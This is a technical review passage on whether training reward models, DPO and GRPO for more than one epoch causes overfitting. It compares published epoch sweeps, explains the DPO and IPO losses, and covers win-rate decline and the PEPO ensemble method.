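Verhoeven and colleagues always left out all of a user's pairs together, so that a model could not learn the user's tastes from their other choices. The scores for single pairs are noisy because the second average is estimated from only five models per pair.

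They then trained a small network to predict the scores from features of the responses and users. Two kinds of pairs stood out:

- **Pairs with a large margin.** These are the easy comparisons already mentioned. A larger margin improved the models' results much more on pairs they had trained on than on unseen pairs.
- **Pairs that went against a model's reputation.** The reward models learned which of the 21 language models in PRISM people usually liked, and ranked them in nearly the same order as the users did. When someone preferred a response from an unpopular model, the reward models had to memorize the exception.

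One language model wrote all the responses in Community Alignment, so the reward models could not use which model wrote a response as a shortcut. On this dataset, they memorized the choices of users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The reward models never received users' education or recruitment wave and could only infer them from prompts and choices. On both datasets, they also tended to favor responses that complied with a request and did much worse when people preferred a refusal.

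These features explained only 39% of the variation in memorization scores on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment. The results also come from models that Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three epochs, two more than gave the best validation results. A one-epoch model may rely on the same shortcuts, but they did not measure its memorization separately.

### Reward models that improved with a second epoch

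*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence against the rule. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good response above three others, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, the data, the learning rate and the number of epochs. The table shows average benchmark scores from their first comparison of epoch counts. The Tülu data has 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork data has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets.

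| Base model | Data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tülu | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

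A second epoch raised the average at the two lower learning rates and reduced it at the highest. A third epoch never improved on the second. Elsewhere in the paper, reward models listed with identical settings differ by about one point, so the gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points on the Tülu data are probably real, but the gains in the last two rows could be noise.

Some of the benefit may come from more training rather than from repeating the data. Three epochs at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$ gave the same score as one epoch at $3 \times 10^{-6}$. One epoch at a rate somewhat above $3 \times 10^{-6}$ might therefore match two epochs at $3 \times 10^{-6}$, but Malik and colleagues did not test this, since the next rate they tried was almost seven times as high.

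They also listed the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data, and eight of these models had trained for two epochs. Two epochs can therefore produce a competitive reward model, but this doesn't show that two are usually better than one, because they chose each winner from runs that also differed in other settings, and they did not try every setting with every combination.

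### Effects on policies

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still work poorly in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore used 17 of their reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO, and averaged each resulting policy's scores over nine tests. They also tried best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model picks one of 16 responses without changing the language model.

Four pairs of reward models in these experiments differ only in the number of epochs. The table shows how each score changed with more epochs. The human-preference scores come from another benchmark, PPE, and measure how well a reward model predicts people's choices between chatbot responses.

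| Data and learning rate | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | Human preference | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu and Skywork, $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 → 2 | 64.8 → 68.7 | 61.9 → 61.8 | 59.9 → 59.8 | 51.7 → 52.4 |
| Skywork, $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 → 2 | 65.6 → 66.7 | 61.0 → 61.1 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 49.2 → 50.0 |
| Tülu, $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2 → 3 | 60.0 → 59.9 | 62.6 → 60.6 | 60.1 → 59.6 | 52.2 → 51.2 |
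| Tülu, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 → 3 | 55.6 → 49.8 | 62.5 → 59.5 | 60.7 → 60.2 | 51.5 → 48.0 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that training a reward model for several epochs does not inherently harm the policy. The table supports this, although the policy did slightly worse with the multi-epoch reward model in all four comparisons. Two reward models with identical settings gave policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3, a difference of 0.8 points, and only the fall of 1.5 points in the second row is larger than that.

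However, PPO scores were a weak test of reward model quality. The reward model in the last row lost 5.8 points on RewardBench 2, yet its policy reached 60.2, about as high as any other. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each policy's training, which would hide any later decline. In the Iterative Data Smoothing experiments, policies trained against an ordinary reward model improved at first and lost true reward only after a few thousand steps.

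The reward model's base model affected the policy's performance much more than the number of epochs did. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2, but the Tülu policy trained with it improved only from 54.1 to 54.5.

### Five epochs with little change in accuracy

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets to study why reinforcement learning makes responses longer. For one analysis they trained for five epochs and reported that accuracy on held-out pairs had not fallen significantly by the end. They trained the reward models used for reinforcement learning for one or two epochs, stopping when held-out accuracy stopped rising. Training on some altered versions of the data took longer to reach that point.

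This conflicts less with the results of Verhoeven and colleagues than it appears to. Singhal and colleagues don't report accuracy by epoch or validation loss. Their WebGPT dataset, which consists of human judgments of answers to questions, has about 1,600 test pairs. With accuracy near 62%, the margin of error is about ±2.4 points, so a fall of two or three points, as on PRISM and Community Alignment, would be hard to distinguish from chance.

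The models of Singhal and colleagues also seem to have memorized much less than those of Verhoeven and colleagues. In the Singhal study, the score gap stayed near zero for most training pairs from the second epoch to the fifth, whereas Verhoeven and colleagues' models gave high probabilities to the correct choice for most of their training pairs after three epochs. Five epochs may therefore have been harmless for Singhal and colleagues because their models were still uncertain about most of the data.

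### Epoch counts in other recipes

Several recent recipes use more than one epoch. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a reward model with LoRA for two epochs, and limits training to reduce the risk of brittle reward patterns. *OR Else* (2026) trains for three epochs on 8,000 pairs, but trains only a network of about a million parameters on top of a frozen language model.

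In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 language models as reward models with two loss functions. They used one epoch for the Bradley-Terry loss and two for the regression loss, which trains a model to predict ratings, such as helpfulness, on a fixed scale.

| Reward model | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | $4 \times 10^{-5}$, then $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1, then a second stage on new data |
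| *Nemotron-Cascade* | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| *RLBFF*, Bradley-Terry | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues, regression | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ to $9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2 |
| Singhal and colleagues | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | usually 1 to 2 |
| *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2 |
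| *OR Else* | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 3 |

A regression model should be less prone to the kind of overfitting seen in Bradley-Terry models. If the rating is 4, the loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly 4 and rises if it predicts a higher number. But Ahrabian and colleagues took both epoch counts from earlier recipes and did not test others. They also saved a checkpoint every 20 updates and kept the Bradley-Terry model with the best validation accuracy, so the final model may have trained for less than a full epoch.

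### Why the results differ

The learning rate is the only proposed explanation that anyone has tested directly against the number of epochs. Malik and colleagues found that it can determine whether a second epoch helps or hurts. It may also explain Cohere's collapse, since the peak rate in Cohere's first stage was twice the highest rate that Malik and colleagues tried, although Cohere used large batches. It doesn't explain the result in *Nemotron-Cascade*, where one epoch was best even though Malik and colleagues' models would probably have improved with a second epoch at the same rate.

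The effect of extra epochs also seems to depend on the test. Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch improved scores on RewardBench 2, which has mostly clear right and wrong answers, but made almost no difference to the prediction of human preferences. Three epochs lowered the human-preference score by 2.0 points compared with two epochs, and by 3.0 points compared with one at the highest learning rate. Verhoeven and colleagues saw falls of about the same size on human preference data. An overfitted model may still score clearly wrong answers low while getting worse at ranking acceptable answers of similar quality. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on only four comparisons.

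The difference between loss and accuracy is a weaker explanation. Overconfidence can raise validation loss without changing accuracy, but Verhoeven and colleagues found that both got worse. Malik and colleagues did not report loss on held-out preference pairs, so their two-epoch models could have been more overconfident even where their rankings improved.

Label noise could also contribute. In PRISM, each label records one person's taste, and even the best reward model predicted only 65% of choices. GPT-4o labeled all of the Tülu pairs, and a single AI judge is likely to be more consistent than hundreds of people. Repeating consistent labels should do less harm because the model has fewer random choices to memorize. Malik and colleagues trained some models on reversed preferences, but only for one epoch, so they did not test this.

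*HelpSteer2-Preference* shows how much noise careful filtering can remove. Its developers had three to five people judge most pairs, kept the three most similar judgments, and dropped pairs on which these still differed widely or averaged out to no preference. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The cleaned dataset has only 6,766 training pairs, so it would be a good dataset for testing whether cleaner labels make training for multiple epochs safer.

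The same work includes a different kind of second pass, with new labels. The developers first trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings, then trained it further on preferences between the same responses. The model scored 93.0 on the original RewardBench after the first stage. After the second, it scored 92.7 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and 93.7 with a loss that gave more weight to stronger preferences. Training on the same responses again did little or no damage when the labels and loss changed. This fits the idea that repeating the labels causes much of the overfitting, but no run repeated the original labels for comparison.

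Dataset size alone can't account for the disagreement. Cohere had millions of samples and reported the worst outcome, while Malik and colleagues saw small or moderate gains with 80,000 and 270,000 pairs. Larger models may overfit sooner, which would be consistent with the results for *Nemotron-Cascade*. When Verhoeven and colleagues repeated their PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, it memorized slightly more than the 1-billion-parameter model and was hardly better on unseen pairs. They did not compare the best number of epochs for the two sizes, and nobody has published that comparison for small and very large reward models trained on the same data.

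Training fewer parameters might also help. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several studies in which language models fine-tuned with adapters such as LoRA memorized less than fully fine-tuned ones. But their own models, trained using LoRA on only 2% of the parameters, still did best after one epoch. *OR Else* restricts training much further, but without a comparison it is unclear whether this is why three epochs are safe.

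None of these studies compares repeated pairs with new pairs from the same source at an equal number of updates, the way Kopiczko and colleagues did for reasoning traces. The nearest comparison is between two of Malik and colleagues' runs at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Training for one epoch on the Tülu and Skywork data together, about 350,000 pairs, gave a score of 67.9, while training for two epochs on the Tülu data alone, 540,000 pairs counting repeats, gave 63.5. The Skywork data was especially useful for safety and for recognizing off-topic answers, so the combined run may have done better because it covered more skills.

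## Overfitting in direct preference optimization

DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model, but it computes the scores from the language model's own probabilities. Overconfident scores therefore change the model's text directly, with no reinforcement learning stage in between. This could make DPO even less tolerant of repeated data than reward models, many of which do best after one epoch. Published results are mixed. Some models were best within the first quarter of an epoch, while others kept improving for three epochs.

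### The loss and the implicit reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on preferences, which is for the policy to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The distance is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy $\pi$ generates. The policy maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ penalizes moving away more heavily.

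This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response, which is impractical. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$:

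$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The implicit reward of a response is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It starts at zero for every response, because the policy and the reference model are initially identical, and becomes positive for responses that training has made more probable. The margin of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

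The DPO loss has no separate KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint enters only through the reference model's probabilities. DPO also never samples from the policy during training, so it doesn't measure the divergence it is supposed to limit.

### What another pass does to one pair

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The gradient is scaled by $\beta$ times a weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is the probability of the wrong ordering under the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

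The table shows how the weight shrinks as the margin grows. The last two columns give the gap, in nats (the unit of natural logarithms), that each margin requires between the two log-probability ratios.

| Margin | Weight | Gap at β = 0.1 | Gap at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 30 | 300 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 50 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 100 | 1,000 |

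As in a reward model, the gradient shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 5 requires a gap of 50 nats, so training must multiply the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Spread evenly over two responses of 250 tokens each, this is only 0.1 nats per token, which makes each token of the chosen response about 11% more probable and each token of the rejected response about 10% less probable.

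If a pair has a margin of 3 after the first epoch, its gradient weight in the second epoch is about a tenth of what it was in the first. If each update widens the margin in proportion to this weight, each further unit of margin eventually takes about 2.7 times as many updates as the one before. Stopping after a few epochs therefore limits the margin in practice, even though the loss does not.

A pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88, so the weighting also shifts later epochs toward pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Some of these pairs are hard but correctly labeled, and others are mislabeled.

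A small $\beta$ delays this slowdown. At a gap of 50 nats, the weight is 0.007 if $\beta$ is 0.1 but still 0.38 if $\beta$ is 0.01. A small $\beta$ also shrinks the gradient, which is multiplied by $\beta$, but optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp rescale gradients and largely cancel that effect.

### Why the penalty fails, and a loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that DPO's KL penalty can stop working altogether. By the exact solution above, the best policy satisfies

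$$\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} \times e^{(r^+ - r^-)/\beta}$$

Suppose 80% of people prefer the first of two responses, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 4$, or 1.39. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds by four. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it multiplies them by about a million. Both factors are finite, and $\beta$ controls their size.

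With only one label per pair, however, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, as it is for a reward model, so the rejected response gets a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$. Shared parameters and the limited number of updates, rather than the KL penalty, keep real models from reaching this point.

A separate reward model gives some protection against this. Developers stop training it early or regularize it, which keeps its reward gaps finite, so the KL penalty in reinforcement learning can balance them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial for keeping the policy close to the reference model, and that DPO loses it by skipping the reward model.

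They proposed another loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). Let $h$ be the gap between the two log-probability ratios:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The target comes from counting each pair twice. In one direction, the label is 1 and the target for $h$ is $1/\beta$. In the other, the label is 0 and the target is 0. The best compromise is halfway between them. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training aims for a gap of 5 nats and pushes the gap back down if it gets larger, so additional epochs have a finite endpoint. (Some later papers use a target of $1/\beta$, so values of $\beta$ are not always comparable.)

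If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and everyone prefers the first, DPO moves the first one's probability toward 100% for any $\beta$. IPO gives it a probability of 99.3% at a $\beta$ of 0.1, 62% at 1 and 51% at 10. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in simulations with three options and one label per pair. After 18,000 updates, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the option that won every comparison, at every strength of the penalty. IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

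They tested IPO only on such toy problems, but their reasoning has been influential. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), for example, favors IPO because DPO's unbounded implicit reward can outweigh the KL term.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can fit the IPO loss perfectly and still assign the rejected response a higher probability, because the loss targets only a finite shift from the reference model. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 20 nats, a target shift of 5 nats toward the preferred response leaves the rejected one ahead by 15.

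### How the chosen response can become less probable

Both losses depend only on the difference between the two responses. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO can reach a margin of 5 by raising the chosen response's log-probability by 25 nats and lowering the rejected one's by 25. It can also reach that margin by lowering the chosen response's by 20 nats and the rejected one's by 70. The loss is the same, but in the second case the chosen response becomes about 500 million times less probable.

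The second outcome is common, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out. One reason is that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If the reference model then matches the distribution of those responses, no other model can give them a higher log-probability on average:

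$$\text{average over chosen responses of } \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} \approx -\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) \le 0$$

Any move away from such a reference model makes the chosen responses less probable on average. This argument is weaker when other models generated the chosen responses and the reference model was not trained on them.

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so if both responses in a pair become less probable, the probability they lose must go to responses outside the pair, and neither loss determines which ones. Suppose there are three possible responses, each with a probability of one third under the reference model, and the dataset contains only one comparison, between the first two. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the IPO loss is lowest when the first response is 148 times as probable as the second. The table shows two policies that meet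 this target exactly.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Not in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Policy A | 66.2% | 0.4% | 33.3% |
| Policy B | 1.5% | 0.01% | 98.5% |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single best policy only if the data cover every response that the reference model can produce, but a real dataset covers only a tiny fraction of them. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes IPO on the same grounds, because IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but doesn't keep either probability near the reference model's.

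Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small recurrent network that made three choices in a row, each from three options. They first trained it on three of the 27 possible sequences, then on a single preference between two of those three. DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method with a hinge loss) all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the dataset, often concentrating it on a few of them. The results varied between runs, and in one DPO run the chosen sequence kept much of its probability.

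A moderate decline in the probability of the chosen responses doesn't necessarily hurt the model. In one set of language-model experiments, text quality first rose as this probability fell, and dropped only after the decline passed a certain point. The model needs some freedom to write better responses than those in the dataset, but the loss doesn't indicate which unseen responses are better.

### Adding a likelihood term

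A common remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{DPO loss} - \lambda \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$$

The added term penalizes any fall in the chosen response's probability, so it would favor policy A over policy B in the table. Its effect relative to the DPO term also grows over repeated epochs, because the DPO push on the chosen response is $\beta$ times the weight and fades as the margin grows, while the added term's push stays at $\lambda$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, $\lambda$ is 0.005 and both terms sum log-probabilities over tokens, the added term becomes the stronger one at a margin of about 3. Further epochs then increasingly resemble SFT on the chosen responses and carry the same risks of memorization.

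The evidence for a benefit is mixed. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) compares DPO with and without the added term on eight downstream tasks, using Llama 3 8B. When training started from the base model, the average score was 59.7 with DPO alone and 59.5 with the added term. When it started from the instruction-tuned model, the averages were 62.1 and 64.2. These tasks measure whether the model keeps its general skills, which is only part of answer quality.

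### Quality can peak within the first epoch

Three outcomes of DPO training need separate measurements:

- Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response.
- Text quality is usually a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed alternative.
- Distance is the KL divergence from the reference model.

Margins of 0.1 and 5 count equally as correct, so accuracy can level off while the distance keeps growing. Accuracy is also measured on text that other models or people wrote, while the win rate is measured on the policy's own text.

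Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured all three. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$. Each run lasted one epoch. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset.

With a small $\beta$, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch. The win rate then fell while the KL divergence kept rising. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still increasing for about the first 150. Each run was evaluated at only a few checkpoints, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

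Since no pair had appeared twice, repetition can't explain this decline. A formula from earlier work on reward models described the relationship between win rate and distance well:

$$\text{win rate} \approx d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve rises to a peak and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. By this account, a second epoch does harm if it moves the policy past the peak, which a single epoch with a small $\beta$ can also do.

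The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same $\beta$, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. This result is better evidence for a finite target than the toy problems are, although the same experiments with the small network showed that IPO can also move probability to unseen responses.

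Neither preference accuracy nor training loss helped find the peak. For DPO and SLiC, preference accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO, the weak correlation came entirely from larger models doing better on both measures.

Part of the decline may come from models learning simple features such as length. Response length explained much more of the variation in implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones. But correcting for length did not prevent the decline in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, so length can't be the only cause.

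### Accuracy that barely changes over three epochs

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) varied the number of DPO epochs in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 labels responses from many language models. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs.

| β | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
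|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 78.1% | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| 0.03 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 80.0% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| 0.1 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 79.1% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| 0.1 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 80.0% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| Average | | 79.3% | 80.0% | 79.5% |

The averages differ by less than one point. In their main experiments, accuracy in this setting had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across random seeds, so most of the differences could be noise. At the higher learning rate, the third epoch lowered accuracy by about one point in both cases. At the lower rate, three epochs did better than one. Malik and colleagues found a similar interaction between learning rate and epochs in reward models.

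Lin and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models on the same data. A second epoch changed the reward models' accuracy by +0.1, −0.5 and −0.8 points at the lowest, middle and highest learning rates. Lin and colleagues chose one epoch for reward models and two for DPO, though the sweep shows only a small difference between the methods.

Flat accuracy doesn't show that the extra epochs were harmless to the policy. Lin and colleagues did not measure the quality of the policy's text or its distance from the reference model for each number of epochs. The implicit reward also generalized worse than an ordinary reward model, with accuracy 3% lower on average over five settings with unfamiliar prompts or responses. A policy trained for longer may write increasingly unfamiliar text, and held-out pairs from the original dataset can't test how accurate the implicit reward is on that text.

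### A model that fitted its pairs and still improved

The best-known evidence for running several epochs of DPO comes from *Zephyr* (2023). It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on chat data and then trained it on UltraFeedback with DPO for one to three epochs. After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked every training pair correctly, which the paper describes as strong overfitting. But the model that scored highest on MT-Bench, a small test of conversation, was trained for one epoch of SFT and three of DPO.

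The margins and the policy can keep changing after accuracy reaches 100%, with the margins still growing, so the extra epochs could still improve the text, as further SFT epochs did for InstructGPT.

If the model had trained for more than one SFT epoch, longer DPO training lowered its performance. The developers don't explain why. Longer SFT makes a model more confident, which may have made it harder for DPO to change the model without damaging it. The same may happen in reinforcement learning.

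*PHOENIX* (2024), a German-language model with a similar recipe, used a single DPO epoch because its developers considered Zephyr's improvement from further epochs marginal. Its training accuracy was 79%, which is consistent with Zephyr's perfect score because accuracy during a first epoch is measured on pairs the model hasn't trained on yet.

*THaLLE* (2024), a report on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models for financial analysis, found that DPO overfitted more slowly than SFT on practice exam questions. Its developers suggest that the reference model restrained DPO, but they give no scores by epoch. DPO also taught the models less, and a method that changes a model less would be expected to overfit it more slowly. On the 2020 exam, Qwen2-7B improved from 57.4% to 66.8% with SFT but only to 58.9% with DPO.

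### Training until the win rate falls

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters with DPO on UltraFeedback, using a $\beta$ of 0.1, and tested the model after every epoch on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters compared each answer with one from the model before DPO. The win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped considerably for every starting model they tested.

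The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was again the wrong one to choose, and win rates were often better where the loss was higher. The running times that Barla and colleagues report suggest that developers can monitor text quality during training, although the paper rules out early stopping on the grounds that they can't. One epoch of DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model took 3.6 hours, while generating and judging a full set of test answers took about half an hour. A developer could do this once per epoch, using separate prompts for the final test so that the choice of checkpoint doesn't inflate the result.

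Their alternative, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), works as follows:

1. Split the preference data into two to four parts and train a separate adapter on each, with a slightly modified DPO loss.
2. For each next token, take the lowest probability that any adapter gives it.
3. Rescale these minimums so that they add up to one, and choose the next token from the result.

If one adapter overrates a response because of a few misleading pairs, the others probably don't, so the combined policy rarely generates it. With two or three adapters, the win rate rose and then stayed level over further epochs.

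The table gives win rates at each method's best epoch. The SFT+DPO version adds a likelihood term with $\lambda = 0.005$ on both chosen and rejected responses, so it is a somewhat different remedy from the one above. χ²PO adds a stronger penalty for deviating from the reference model.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| χ²PO | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| SFT+DPO | 69.7% | 72.4% |

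PEPO's guarantee is proved for a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and responses. In that setting, PEPO performs nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. The corresponding guarantee for DPO requires the data to cover the responses of every possible policy. PEPO's theorem also requires many more adapters than the experiments used. For one prompt with 20 possible responses and 95% confidence, it requires 32 adapters, but three worked best in a simulation of that size.

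An exact but slower version of PEPO samples a response from one adapter and accepts it less often when any of the others assigns it a low probability. As the adapters trained for more epochs, the acceptance rate fell toward zero, because each adapter had moved toward responses to which at least one other assigned a low probability. This suggests that repetition made each adapter fit details of its own share of the data.

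### Why the best number of epochs differs

| Study | Preference labels | Measure | Epochs compared | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues | people | win rate, GPT-4 as judge | up to 1 | first quarter, with small β |
| *Zephyr* | GPT-4 | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-4 | accuracy on held-out pairs | 1 to 3 | 2, by less than a point |
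| Barla and colleagues | GPT-4 | win rate, Llama 3 as judge | several | within the first few |

The value of $\beta$ explains part of the disagreement, since the early peaks occurred mainly in runs with a weak constraint. The source of the labels may explain more of it. For Zephyr, GPT-4 both supplied the labels and graded the test, so fitting the labels more closely could raise the score by matching GPT-4's preferences. For the Reddit summaries, people supplied the labels and GPT-4 judged the results. Barla and colleagues used a different judge from the one that labeled their data and still saw improvement beyond the first epoch, so using the same model to label and judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

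The number of epochs varies between recipes. Zephyr used three, Lin and colleagues used two, and PHOENIX and the Olmo 3 7B experiments in *WildTrace* used one. None of these studies compares repeated pairs with new pairs at an equal number of updates, so they can't separate the effect of repetition from that of moving further from the reference model.

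## Reusing prompts in reinforcement learning

A second epoch of reinforcement learning repeats the prompts, but the policy samples new responses to them. This resembles Sheikh's fresh-solution training, which avoided the damage that repeated texts caused. In reinforcement learning, however, the solutions come from the policy being trained, so they become less varied if its output distribution narrows.

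### One step of GRPO

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, or a close relative. The size of a response's push up or down depends on its advantage. For a response with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If seven are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65.

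GRPO also limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Let $\rho$ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The objective for that token is

$$\min\left[\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right]$$

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, set the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. Once a token in a good response is 20% more probable than when the policy sampled it, raising its probability further no longer improves the clipped objective. This limit resets each time a prompt is reused, because the new responses come from the current policy, so it doesn't restrict how far the policy moves over many epochs. A KL penalty can restrict this, but theirs had a weight of only 0.001.

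### How a prompt gets used up

If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 32 | Reward variance, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 100% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 90% | 100% | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 97% | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 28% | 0.01 |
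| 0.999 | 0.8% | 3% | 0.001 |

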